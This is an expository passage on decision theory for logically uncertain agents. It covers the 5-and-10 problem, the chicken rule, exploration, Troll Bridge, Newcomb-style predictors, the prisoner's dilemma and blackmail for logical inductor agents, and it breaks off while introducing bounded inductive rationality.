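# Logical inductors and decision theory: Newcomb-style problems and bargaining under logical uncertainty

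## Taking five dollars when ten are on offer

An agent with limited computing power can be uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. It may not know whether a distant digit of pi is even, although calculation alone would settle the question. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. It matters for decisions whose outcome depends on a calculation, including a calculation of what the agent itself will do. The agent can then act on its latest mathematical beliefs or on those it held before it did the calculation, and the two sometimes recommend different choices.

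The 5-and-10 problem is the simplest test case for an agent that reasons about itself. The agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, it values only money, and nobody is trying to predict or trick it. It should take the ten. *5-and-10*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, gives the faulty reasoning in everyday terms: I always go for the most money, so if I were to pick the five, the five would have to be worth more than the ten, so I should pick the five. Several sensible-looking designs reach the same conclusion, though nobody would design an agent to reason this way.

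Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, set the problem for an agent whose beliefs come from a logical inductor, the market-like process that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day $n$ the process puts a price on every mathematical sentence, to be read as a probability, and some of those sentences concern what the agent, itself a known program, will output. On day $n$ the agent outputs $A_n$, either 5 or 10, and receives utility $U_n = A_n/10$, so 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten. It follows this rule, where $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the expectation according to that day's prices:

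$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10) \\ 10 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

One would hope that $A_n$ converges to 10. Garrabrant argued that for some logical inductors it converges to 5.

The market's traders are efficiently computable strategies for buying and selling shares in sentences. A share pays 1 if its sentence turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out to be false. By definition, no trader that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profit at a logical inductor's prices.

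The argument depends on how conditional bets work. To bet on an outcome $X$ conditional on $C$, a trader buys one share in "$X$ and $C$" and sells $p$ shares in $C$, where $p$ is the market's current probability of $X$ given $C$. The sale pays for the purchase, so the bet costs nothing up front. If $C$ is true, the trader gains $1-p$ if $X$ is also true and loses $p$ if it isn't. If $C$ is false, both kinds of share are worthless, so the trader neither gains nor loses.

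A trader with most of the market's wealth can spend it all on conditional bets that hold $\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5)$ at about 0.5 and $\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10)$ at about 0. The agent then takes the five. The trader loses nothing, because its estimate for the five was accurate and its bets on the ten, though based on a badly wrong estimate, lapse when the agent doesn't take the ten. The next day it still has all its money and does the same again. A poorer trader with better judgement cannot move the price, and it cannot profit from being right, because its bets on the ten lapse too. The market still counts as a logical inductor because the definition rules out only prices that some trader could exploit for unlimited profit.

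The construction assumes that the market learns each day's action and utility in time for the next round. If it doesn't, the trader can use the same strategy on a subsequence of days that are far enough apart. The construction shows only that some logical inductor fails, not that a typical one does. A commenter on the post asked whether such a rich trader was representative of the real difficulty. Sam Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so people analyse worst cases instead. He expected failures of this kind to correspond to real ones, but called that a difficult question.

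### The same failure in agents that search for proofs

The problem is older than logical inductors. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that has its own source code and that of its universe. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5 I get $x$, and if I take 10 I get $y$". If it finds such a proof with $x > y$, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five.

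The reason is Löb's theorem. Take a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Löb's theorem says that if PA proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then PA proves $P$. In symbols, with $\Box$ for "provable":

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". Suppose $P$ is provable. Then the agent will find the proof and take the five, which makes the first half of $P$ true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves $P$, and the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

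The statement about the ten is a *spurious counterfactual*, meaning that it is true only because the agent never takes the ten. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) traced a version of this derivation line by line and found that it requires the agent to know something about the order in which it would come across proofs. Without that knowledge, the agent cannot get from "a proof exists" to "I will find that proof first". Searching for short proofs first helps when the universe is as simple as this one. According to Demski and Garrabrant, it stops helping once someone rewrites the universe as an equivalent program that is harder to predict, because then the spurious proof may be the shortest.

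Vladimir Nesov proposed a patch called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Before weighing any payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will *not* take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. If PA is sound, no such proof can exist, since the agent would falsify it. The agent therefore never learns its own choice in advance, and the vacuous statements never become provable. Benson-Tilsen showed that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, some form of this trick is the only search strategy that guarantees the best action. He did not much like the rule, because the agent undermines its own self-knowledge and it is unclear whether an agent with the rule would delete it if given the chance.

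A search procedure that starts from the best outcome and works down gets similar protection without a separate rule, as Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If PA could prove that the agent avoids some action, it could also prove, vacuously, that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then either take that action, which is a contradiction, or take another action that provably does just as well. This protection holds only when the procedure reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein also apply the procedure to a program that always outputs Low, where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The program provably never outputs Med, so "Med leads to 3" is provable, and the procedure can name Med as the best action.

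A proof-searching agent believes a falsehood about the ten because logic makes it vacuously true, while Garrabrant's agent believes one because no bet ever tests it. That difference suggests a repair, which Eisenstat proposed in the comments on Garrabrant's post. The inductor's prices would have to respect propositional logic and give probability 1 to anything already proved. "If $A_n = 10$ then $U_n = 1$" follows almost immediately from the definition of $U_n$. Once the market gives this statement probability 1, the expectation for the ten must be 1 as long as taking the ten has nonzero probability, and no trader, however wealthy, can hold it at 0. As Eisenstat acknowledged, the repair doesn't help when the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience, which is the kind of decision the logical inductor was meant to handle.

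An ordinary logical inductor may already do part of this. *passing troll bridge* notes that the standard construction limits each trader's losses by scaling down a trade only if the trader could go over budget in some world still consistent with what has been proved. Once a sentence is proved, buying it can no longer lose money in any such world, so even a trader with a tiny budget may buy as many shares as it can specify. If a proof that the ten pays 10 is found in time, that trader outweighs the rich one. The post concludes that the rich-trader argument is invalid as it stands, but it also reports a strong suspicion that a suitable ordering of proofs could push any given logical inductor towards either bill. The 2017 proof is therefore in doubt, but nothing in the definition of a logical inductor guarantees that the agent takes the ten.

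### Exploration

The reader who asked about the rich trader suggested funding other traders so that the market always gives each action a probability of at least some small $\varepsilon$. Eisenstat answered that this alone doesn't make the rich trader lose money, because it loses only if the agent actually takes the ten dollars now and then.

Exploration, which means taking every action with some small frequency to test beliefs about it, makes that happen. Garrabrant puts two clauses in front of the original rule, with $P_n$ for the day's prices:

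$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } P_n(A_n = 5) < \varepsilon \\ 10 & \text{if } P_n(A_n = 10) < \varepsilon \\ 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10) \\ 10 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the chicken rule with a threshold. If the agent settled on the five, the price of "$A_n = 10$" would sink, and once it fell below $\varepsilon$ the agent would take the ten. Bets on the ten would then be settled, and the rich trader would lose money on its claim that the ten is worth nothing, which it cannot keep doing. Garrabrant's guarantee is that the agent converges to taking the ten on all but a proportion $\varepsilon$ of days, in the sense that the lower density of fives is at most $\varepsilon$. This means that the share of days so far on which the agent took the five drops below any given number greater than $\varepsilon$ infinitely often, though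 it may rise in between.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if it could, it could treat exploration days as a separate kind of case and apply nothing it learned on them to ordinary days. The threshold rule prevents this, because the agent takes an action whenever it confidently predicts that it will avoid that action.

In the toy problem, the agent loses only half a unit of utility on a few days. In other problems the loss can be ruinous, because the agent never stops deliberately taking actions it believes are bad. If one option is fatal and the agent tries it with independent probability 0.001 at each decision, it has about a 63 per cent chance of dying within a thousand decisions.

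Garrabrant thought the other drawback was larger. An agent that explores can take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it, and the consequences can differ. The two may take different amounts of computing time, and other agents may find one easier to predict. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The agent might benefit from stealing as a rare, random experiment, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing, but it would lose the job if stealing were a settled habit. An agent that learns only from its experiments would therefore take theft to be beneficial when a habit of it is harmful. The same difference between exploratory and deliberate actions determines what such an agent does in Newcomb's problem.

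Leaving the agent uncertain about its own action, without forcing it to experiment, is no better. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that will almost certainly take a poor action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Every probability the agent needs is now well defined. But if it assumes that it takes the best action, it must also assume that it has been damaged and should pay a large sum for a reset. The best action therefore looks expensive, even though it is only correlated with the damage and would not cause it.

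### Troll Bridge

Exploration and the chicken rule both sometimes make the agent take an action for reasons other than its merits. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski (2019) presents a problem that punishes this, and credits the results to Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and not crossing is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, for a payoff of −10, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge when PA is inconsistent. An earlier version without the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, pays 10 for the risky action if PA is consistent, 0 if it is not, and 5 for the alternative.

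Consider an agent that chooses the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays put by default. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, but the agent crosses anyway. It does so only if PA also proves a better payoff for crossing. Two different payoffs for crossing imply that the agent does not cross, so PA proves that it doesn't. But PA can also verify that an agent with a proof of the better payoff does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent, so the troll strikes and crossing yields −10. This shows that if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves outright that crossing yields −10. The agent finds this proof and stays put.

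An agent that acts only on proofs can never prove that its own logic is consistent, so perhaps it is right not to cross the bridge. Demski therefore gives a second version with probabilities, in which the agent crosses if it assigns crossing probability 0 (the chicken rule again) and otherwise maximises expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Much the same argument applies. If the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent therefore becomes certain that crossing would end in an explosion, and it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001.

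Demski also considers a logical inductor agent that explores, facing a troll that also punishes exploration. He claims, omitting the proof, that the agent may cross for a long time, collecting 10 on each ordinary crossing and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops. A simple learning agent that does no logical reasoning keeps crossing if it starts out optimistic.

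One reader thought the agent's reasoning for refusing to cross was sound when restated this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Demski partly accepts this for the proof-based agent, but he objects to the agent's certainty and to its reasoning as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory are willing to say that it could, and Demski takes this to be the crux of the disagreement about the proof-based version.

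He did not change his position on the probabilistic agent, because it could cross as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think crossing dumb. He compared it to a chess player who turns down a winning queen sacrifice on the grounds that only bad players give up their queens, and a bad player would botch the follow-up. When the same reader pressed him, he conceded that a dumb-looking move can be fair evidence of more dumb moves to come, but maintained that this cannot be the *whole* reason for calling the move dumb. Another reader suggested that the agent's conditional belief is correct for an onlooker, who should infer that the agent's logic is broken on seeing it step onto the bridge, but is the wrong belief for the agent to use in deciding. That seems the best short diagnosis, though nobody in the exchange had a formal rule for telling the two kinds of belief apart.

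Whether the argument applies to real logical inductors is also disputed. *passing troll bridge* finds that an inductor that becomes certain of a statement as soon as it has a proof probably ends up refusing to cross, while a standard inductor appears able to cross. So the same trust in proofs that helps the agent in the 5-and-10 problem makes it fail here. The post then caps the number of shares a trader may move at once. Under this cap, a proof that crossing leads to disaster no longer forces the market to believe it, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails. A well-funded trader can keep the expected value of crossing above 0.505, compared with 0.5 for staying (this version pays 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for disaster). The trader makes money doing so because ordinary crossings succeed.

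The result depends on proofs of good and bad crossings arriving without bias, and on a conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls that the writer was confident of but did not prove. The capped market is not strictly a logical inductor, though according to the post it keeps all the properties proved in the original paper. In this market, Garrabrant's rich trader would presumably regain its power whenever the agent does not explore.

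A simpler way across would be to stop thinking before finding the proof, or to discard it afterwards. An agent that kept its earlier beliefs would keep getting 10, while one that reasons further gets nothing. A reader proposed this, but Demski was unpersuaded. The Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when most of its other beliefs are still poor. An agent that knew which mathematics not to learn would also have already solved the problem of being updateless about logic, that is, of choosing by an earlier state of belief and keeping to that choice after calculating more.

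## Newcomb's problem with stronger, equal and weaker predictors

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the usual version of Newcomb's problem. Omega, an alien who predicts people extremely well, sets out two boxes and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds a thousand dollars. Box B is opaque, and Omega has put a million dollars in it if and only if it predicted that you would take Box B alone. You can take Box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). People who one-box tend to end up rich. But the contents of Box B can no longer change when you choose, and both boxes together always hold a thousand dollars more than Box B alone.

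Philosophers usually treat Newcomb's problem as a dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory rates an action by what you should expect on learning that you have taken it. It recommends one-boxing because one-boxing is evidence that Box B is full. Causal decision theory rates an action by what it brings about, taking outcomes to depend on actions causally and not merely evidentially (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). It recommends taking both boxes because one-boxing cannot cause Box B to be full.

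Whether a logical inductor agent one-boxes depends on how much the predictor can compute, and above all on whether the predictor can predict when the agent will explore. The agent chooses by expected utility conditional on each action, a rule that resembles evidential decision theory, which recommends one-boxing.

### A predictor no better than the agent

Garrabrant's version keeps the five- and ten-dollar bills and adds a reward for being expected to take the five:

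$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100\cdot P_n(A_n=5)}{1000}$$

Taking the five corresponds to one-boxing, and taking the ten corresponds to two-boxing. The prediction is the market's own price for "the agent takes the five", so the agent and the predictor have the same information about what the agent will do. The reward varies with this price, so a price of 0.3 adds 0.03 to the day's utility.

When the agent chooses, it can look up the day's price, $p$. The five then yields $0.005 + 0.1p$ and the ten yields $0.010 + 0.1p$, so the ten is better by 0.005 whatever $p$ is.

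Over many days, though, the market learns the agent's habits, and $p$ follows them. Suppose the agent explores 1 per cent of the time. If it settles on the ten, $p$ is about 0.01 and an ordinary day yields $(10+1)/1000 = 0.011$. If it settles on the five, $p$ is about 0.99 and an ordinary day yields $(5+99)/1000 = 0.104$, more than nine times as much. In general, if the agent takes the five on a fraction $x$ of days and the market has learned this, the agent averages $(10+95x)/1000$ per day.

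The agent nevertheless ends up taking the ten. Suppose it starts with the better habit, taking the five, and gets 0.104 on ordinary days. Exploration occasionally makes it take the ten, and because the price of the five is still 0.99 on those days, it gets 0.109. Those days settle the market's conditional bets on the ten, so the market's estimate for the ten rises above its estimate for the five, and the agent starts taking the ten deliberately. The price of the five then falls, which lowers both payoffs, but the ten still pays 0.005 more throughout. Once taking the ten has become the habit, the agent gets 0.011 on an ordinary day and 0.006 when it explores by taking the five, so it has no reason to switch back.

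The market's mistake, if it is one, comes from how the agent explores. As in the 5-and-10 problem, exploration has to be unpredictable. For example, the agent can explore on day $n$ whenever a sentence $S_n$ is true, where $S_n$ states that its own price is below $\varepsilon$. If traders could tell that the price would be below $\varepsilon$, they would know that $S_n$ was true and buy it until the price rose. If they could tell that the price would be above $\varepsilon$, they would know that $S_n$ was false and sell it. The price therefore settles near $\varepsilon$, and $S_n$ is true on about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of days, which no trader can pick out in advance.

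But if the market cannot foresee an exploratory five, its price for the five cannot be any higher on that day. A lasting change of habit would move the price, so choice and prediction are linked. Exploration never tests such a change, because it only compares single days under the same habit, and on those days the prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes. Randomised trials are useful because they break the link between a treatment and everything else that might affect the result, but here randomisation breaks the link between choice and prediction, which the reward depends on.

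Conditioning on the action does not restore the link. A logical inductor learns its own prices with increasing accuracy, so the expected value of $p$ given that the agent takes the five converges to $p$. Once the agent knows its general tendency, its actual choice gives it no further evidence about the forecast of a predictor with the same information. Philosophers say that knowledge of the tendency "screens off" the choice from the forecast.

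### A predictor that foresees the exploration

Now replace the market price with the forecast $Q_n$ of a predictor with far more computing power, one that can work out each day whether the agent will explore and which bill it will take. $Q_n$ is then close to 1 on every day when the agent takes the five, whatever its reason, and close to 0 on every day when it takes the ten. The conditional expectations become

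$$\mathbb{E}(U_n \mid A_n=5) = \frac{5+100}{1000} = 0.105, \qquad \mathbb{E}(U_n \mid A_n=10) = \frac{10+0}{1000} = 0.010.$$

An agent in the habit of taking the ten finds that its rare exploratory fives pay more than ten times as much, and it changes its habit. It then keeps the new one, because an exploratory ten brings only 0.010. (Garrabrant's own sentence about this case has the agent ending up on the ten. That must be a slip, since the same sentence has exploratory fives rewarded and exploratory tens punished.)

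| Predictor and habit | Payoff for the five | Payoff for the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Equal predictor, agent usually takes the ten | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Equal predictor, agent usually takes the five | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Predictor that foresees exploration, either habit | 0.105 | 0.010 |

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Write $q_5$ for its average forecast of the five on days when the agent takes the five, and $q_{10}$ for its average forecast of the five on days when the agent takes the ten. The five then leads by

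$$\frac{100\,(q_5-q_{10}) - 5}{1000},$$

which is positive as soon as $q_5$ exceeds $q_{10}$ by more than 0.05. With the sums in the original problem, a thousand dollars against a million, a gap of just over 0.001 would be enough.

A predictor's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will learn. Suppose the predictor always predicts the agent's usual choice, and the agent departs from that choice on 1 per cent of days. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, but $q_5$ and $q_{10}$ are equal and the agent learns to take the ten. If the predictor also correctly predicts one in ten of the departures, with no false alarms, its accuracy rises only to 99.1 per cent, but the gap between $q_5$ and $q_{10}$ becomes 0.1 and the agent learns to take the five.

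### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher posed the opposite case, in which the agent can out-compute the predictor. The predictor knows the agent's decision theory and computing power and reasons from those, without simulating the agent in detail. Before choosing, the agent runs the predictor's entire calculation, learns the prediction, and gives it probability 1. Conditioning on either action cannot change a probability of 1, so the agent treats the contents of Box B as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves Box B empty. The agent's simulation and the predictor's prediction are both correct, and the agent leaves with a thousand dollars.

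The case is uncomfortable because extra computing power seems to hurt the agent. An agent that couldn't simulate the predictor, or that decided without doing so, might have left with a million.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* studies a version of Newcomb's problem for the proof-searching agents of the 5-and-10 problem. In this version, one reasoner can be stronger than another by computing more or by having stronger axioms. The agent and Omega both have oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no ordinary computation can settle. If the agent's axioms let it show that Omega predicts correctly, it can prove that one-boxing yields a million, and it one-boxes. In a second case, the agent has the stronger oracle and Omega has the stronger axioms, those of standard set theory. Omega can then prove that the agent will take both boxes whichever prediction Omega makes,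 so it doesn't fill the opaque box.

With the box empty, this agent can prove that one-boxing yields nothing but cannot prove that it yields a million, even though Omega would have filled the box if the agent had a known tendency to one-box. This asymmetry counts against one possible argument for two-boxing, which is that the agent has no proof that Omega's stronger axioms are consistent and so no reason to trust Omega's predictions.

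For logical inductors the two kinds of strength become one, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, posting as abramdemski, 2017) therefore models the weaker predictor as the agent's own market stopped early. On day $n$ the agent can consult $P_n$, while the predictor can run the market only as far as day $g(n) < n$. The predictor might fill the box when its price for one-boxing is at least 95 per cent, or put in an amount proportional to the price. If the agent settles on one choice, the early market still eventually predicts it. But if the predictor stops early enough, the agent has time to compute the forecast in full before choosing.

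The earlier arithmetic still applies if the prediction in Garrabrant's utility is the early price $P_{g(n)}(A_n=5)$. That price is a known number when the agent chooses, and taking the ten leads by 0.005. Exploration cannot reveal a link between the action and the prediction, because a market stopped earlier cannot foresee an exploratory step that the full market cannot foresee. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes the result in dollars. The weak predictor fails to foresee the rare exploration steps, so the agent learns that two-boxing always earns more, and it two-boxes more and more often until it collects a thousand dollars a round.

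With a cutoff at 95 per cent, the agent loses the million all at once. An agent that one-boxes on 99 per cent of days finds Box B full every day. As it shifts towards two-boxing, it gains a little at first, because the box stays full and it collects the extra thousand more often. Once its rate of one-boxing falls below 95 per cent, the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent's comparison of the two actions was accurate every day.

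The same post describes a rival method, asymptotic decision theory, which one-boxes here. The agent has a finite list of models of its situation. Each model takes a whole decision rule, such as "always one-box", and returns a payoff. The agent discards every model that, when applied to the agent itself, fails to match the payoffs it actually receives. It then picks the remaining model with the highest attainable payoff and follows the rule that does best in that model. In the correct model of this problem, the rule is an input to both the predictor's reasoning and the agent's choice, so the agent compares a million dollars for one-boxing with a thousand for two-boxing. The method doesn't need exploration to make this comparison.

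It has serious faults of its own. The list of models has to be finite, because the agent is optimistic about any model that experience hasn't yet refuted. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, and the list contains, for every $k$, a model in which the button gives $k$ shocks and then pays out forever. However many shocks the agent has had, some unrefuted model predicts that the next press will pay, so the agent keeps pressing. The post also reports a counterexample to the original theorem that the method does at least as well as every rule it considers. Omega predicts which of two boxes this particular agent will take and puts a thousand dollars in the other one. One box is shiny and worth ten dollars as an ornament. Always taking the same box, whether plain or shiny, would average about 500 dollars, but the agent that chooses between them averages about five. The problem could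 be called unfair, but the writer had not managed to define a fair problem and prove the method optimal on fair problems.

### An imitator in the prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent tries to imitate the agent and has about the same computing power, so the opponent cooperates with probability $c$, its current estimate of the chance that the agent will cooperate.

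The agent expects $2c$ if it cooperates and $3c + (1-c) = 1 + 2c$ if it defects, so defection is better by 1 for every value of $c$. But if the agent cooperates on a fraction $x$ of days and the imitator has learned this, so that $c = x$, the agent's average payoff is $1 + x$. This average is 1.99 if it cooperates on 99 per cent of days and 1.01 if it cooperates on 1 per cent.

The agent moves from cooperation to defection in the same way as before. While it mostly cooperates, it occasionally defects at random to explore, and an opponent of similar power cannot predict when. The opponent therefore still cooperates on those days, and the agent gets about 3 by defecting. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both mostly defect from then on. The agent still treats the opponent's move as independent of its own, which is correct on exploration days. If the opponent,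 which imitates the agent, could predict exploration, it would cooperate exactly when the agent did. The agent would then get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it would learn to cooperate.

The general problem, as Demski describes it in *Predictable Exploration*, is that exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, but not what happens when it takes the action predictably. The obvious fix is to explore on a schedule that others can foresee, but this has two difficulties. First, if the agent's own market can also predict the schedule, the agent knows what it is about to do, and its expectations for the other actions are again untested and perhaps undefined. Second, although predictable one-boxing does well in Newcomb's problem, predictable cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma encourages an opponent that doesn't imitate the agent to defect.

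The agent would like to test a conditional way of playing. The post's example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. This gives the other player a reason to be predictably cooperative, and two NicerBots drift towards full cooperation. But the agents discussed here still defect against NicerBot, because they treat it as another imitator whose estimate is already fixed by the time they move. Demski tentatively suggests choosing the way of playing from an earlier state of the market, which other players can foresee.

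### Causal and evidential logical inductor agents

The agent discussed so far is called LIEDT, for evidential decision theory with a logical inductor. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also discussed a causal counterpart, LICDT. LIEDT estimates the expected utility of an action conditional on taking it, while LICDT conditions on *exploring and* taking it. The extra condition is meant to remove the correlations that lead evidential agents to one-box, just as a randomised trial removes correlations from a medical comparison.

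The two agents are much harder to tell apart than the theories they are named after. Both take the ten against an equal predictor, and both take the five against a predictor that foresees exploration. LICDT does so even though causal decision theory is supposed to recommend two-boxing against any predictor. It can learn what causes what only from its random experiments, and in those, taking the five goes with a high forecast. In effect, it treats anything that carries more information about its action than it has itself as a consequence of the action, even a forecast made the day before.

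In a blackmail problem, the same behaviour causes the agent heavy losses. In Arbital's version, an honest sender who is good at prediction writes to a landlord asking for a thousand dollars. The sender states that either the building has termites, which would cost a million dollars to deal with, or the sender predicted that the landlord would pay, but not both. An evidential landlord pays because paying would be evidence that there are no termites, while a causal landlord refuses because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. In Demski's version for logical inductors, a disaster causes a loss of 2 and happens on 1 per cent of rounds, the blackmailer demands 1, and the blackmailer foresees both the disaster and the agent's response, including any exploration.

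LICDT pays, because when it explores after getting the letter, it loses 1 if it pays, since there has been no disaster, and 2 if it refuses, since there has been one. But an agent that always pays gets the letter on the 99 per cent of rounds without a disaster and loses 1.01 per round on average, while an agent that always refuses loses an average of only 0.02.

LICDT and LIEDT can behave differently when the payoff depends on why the agent acted. In an invented example, one action always yields 5, while another yields 8 if the agent takes it as exploration and 2 if the agent chooses it deliberately. LICDT estimates the second action's payoff from the exploratory cases alone, so it expects 8 and keeps choosing that action, though it gets only 2. LIEDT's estimate covers every occasion on which it takes the action. Once it begins to choose the action deliberately, the poor results lower the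 estimate, so it cannot keep choosing the action regularly. Demski sets such cases aside as unfair, because an environment that responds to an agent's reasons can be designed to make any decision theory do badly. For a narrower class, in which the payoff depends smoothly on the agent's action probabilities and otherwise only on the action taken, he conjectures that the two agents can settle into the same patterns of behaviour, given a suitable choice of logical inductor for each. He has proved this only for the case in which each action has its own fixed payoff. Even within the narrower class, the two agents could settle into different patterns if they start from different inductors.

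How an agent explores can also change the outcome. Demski later noticed that if disasters are much rarer than exploration, both agents refuse the blackmailer under the threshold rule, which makes an agent avoid any action it is too sure of taking. Suppose the agent would often pay. Nearly every letter would then come on a round when the agent was going to pay, so after a letter arrived, the market would assign payment a probability close to 1. This would trigger the threshold rule. The agent therefore mostly refuses, which is the profitable response, but it does so only because it is too confident that it will pay.

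The same mechanism does harm when both of Omega's boxes are transparent and Omega fills Box B only if the agent would take Box B alone on seeing it full. The agent would then one-box every time it saw a full box. If this happened often enough, the market would assign a probability near 1 to one-boxing when the box is full. The threshold rule would then make the agent two-box, and Omega would foresee this and leave the box empty. The agent therefore sees a full box only a finite number of times, and after that the box is always empty.

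### The two-boxer's reply

A two-boxer can deny that anything has gone wrong with the agent that gets 0.011 a day. According to Arbital, most decision theorists think that a one-boxer is merely "managing the news", because one-boxing produces evidence that the box is full but does nothing to fill it. On this view, if Omega chooses to enrich one-boxers, that doesn't show that they reason well. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends this position in discussing a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, who judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. He argues that when the boxes are transparent, taking both is rational because it guarantees a thousand dollars more, even though nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and most who take both leave with a thousand.

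The reply fits the equal predictor well. The agent's beliefs are accurate here, unlike in the 5-and-10 problem, where it believed something absurd about the ten-dollar bill. On any given day the ten pays 0.005 more, and the agent can see that day's price.

This behaviour is not unique to logical inductors. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a related result in 2021 for value-based reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates the value of each action from experience. Such a learner can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose chosen actions are all optimal given that policy. Always taking the five against an equal predictor is not ratifiable, because an agent known to take the five would get 0.005 more by taking the ten.

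The stronger predictor is harder for the two-boxer to deal with. A two-boxer wants to know what the choice causes, and the usual way to find out is to choose at random and observe the result. When the agent does this, the forecast varies with its choice. The two-boxer has to say that the experiment is misleading because the predictor foresaw the randomisation. That may well be right, but it depends on already knowing the direction of causation, which an agent that learns about causes only by experiment doesn't know.

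Arbital also disputes the idea that these problems reward irrationality for no good reason. Its example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert when a driver who is very good at detecting lies offers a lift to town for a thousand dollars, payable on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying. But the driver acts out of ordinary self-interest and won't pick up anyone who would refuse to pay for that reason.

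Both sides accept that an agent able to bind itself before the prediction should bind itself to the five, because a commitment made in time causes a high forecast. They disagree about an agent that made no such commitment and has already computed the forecast. If that agent follows the two-boxer's advice, it misses out on most of the available reward, yet by the same advice it would pay for a commitment device if it found one early enough. By its own standards, it would want to replace its way of deciding, so it lacks reflective consistency. I think this is a real defect in a design, though it doesn't show that the last choice, taken by itself, was a mistake.

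A one-boxer has to say how weak a predictor can become before its forecast stops mattering. At the extreme, a one-line program predicts that everybody will take the ten, and the agent should take the ten. The price in a market stopped early, by contrast, depends on what can be worked out about the agent by then. To benefit from that dependence, the agent would have to settle on the five while the market is still calculating, before learning the price that makes the ten look better.

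## Repeated decisions and games between bounded learners

An agent that acts on its latest beliefs can still learn to one-box if it judges rules for choosing by the rewards they have actually brought. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the most developed account of such an agent. In each round, the agent updates on everything it has learned and computed so far. It considers rival rules for choosing, each with a forecast of its own reward, and follows the rules whose forecasts are borne out by the rewards it receives. A logical inductor agent instead forms an expectation conditional on each action.

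The theory is meant to avoid assuming logical omniscience, which means that a rational agent already knows every mathematical truth relevant to its choice. Suppose an agent can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of pi. Standard Bayesian advice is to compute the digit and bet on it if it is 1, but an agent that can't compute the digit can't follow this advice. In other problems, omniscience leads to a contradiction. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option in this same problem and 0 if it doesn't. An omniscient agent would know its choice in advance, but the option it didn't choose would always be better.

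### What the definition requires

In round $t$ the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, outputs an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't pick. The agent cares only about the current round's reward. A hypothesis $h$ is a rule that likewise recommends an option and promises a reward $h_t$. The hypotheses might be all programs that run within some time limit.

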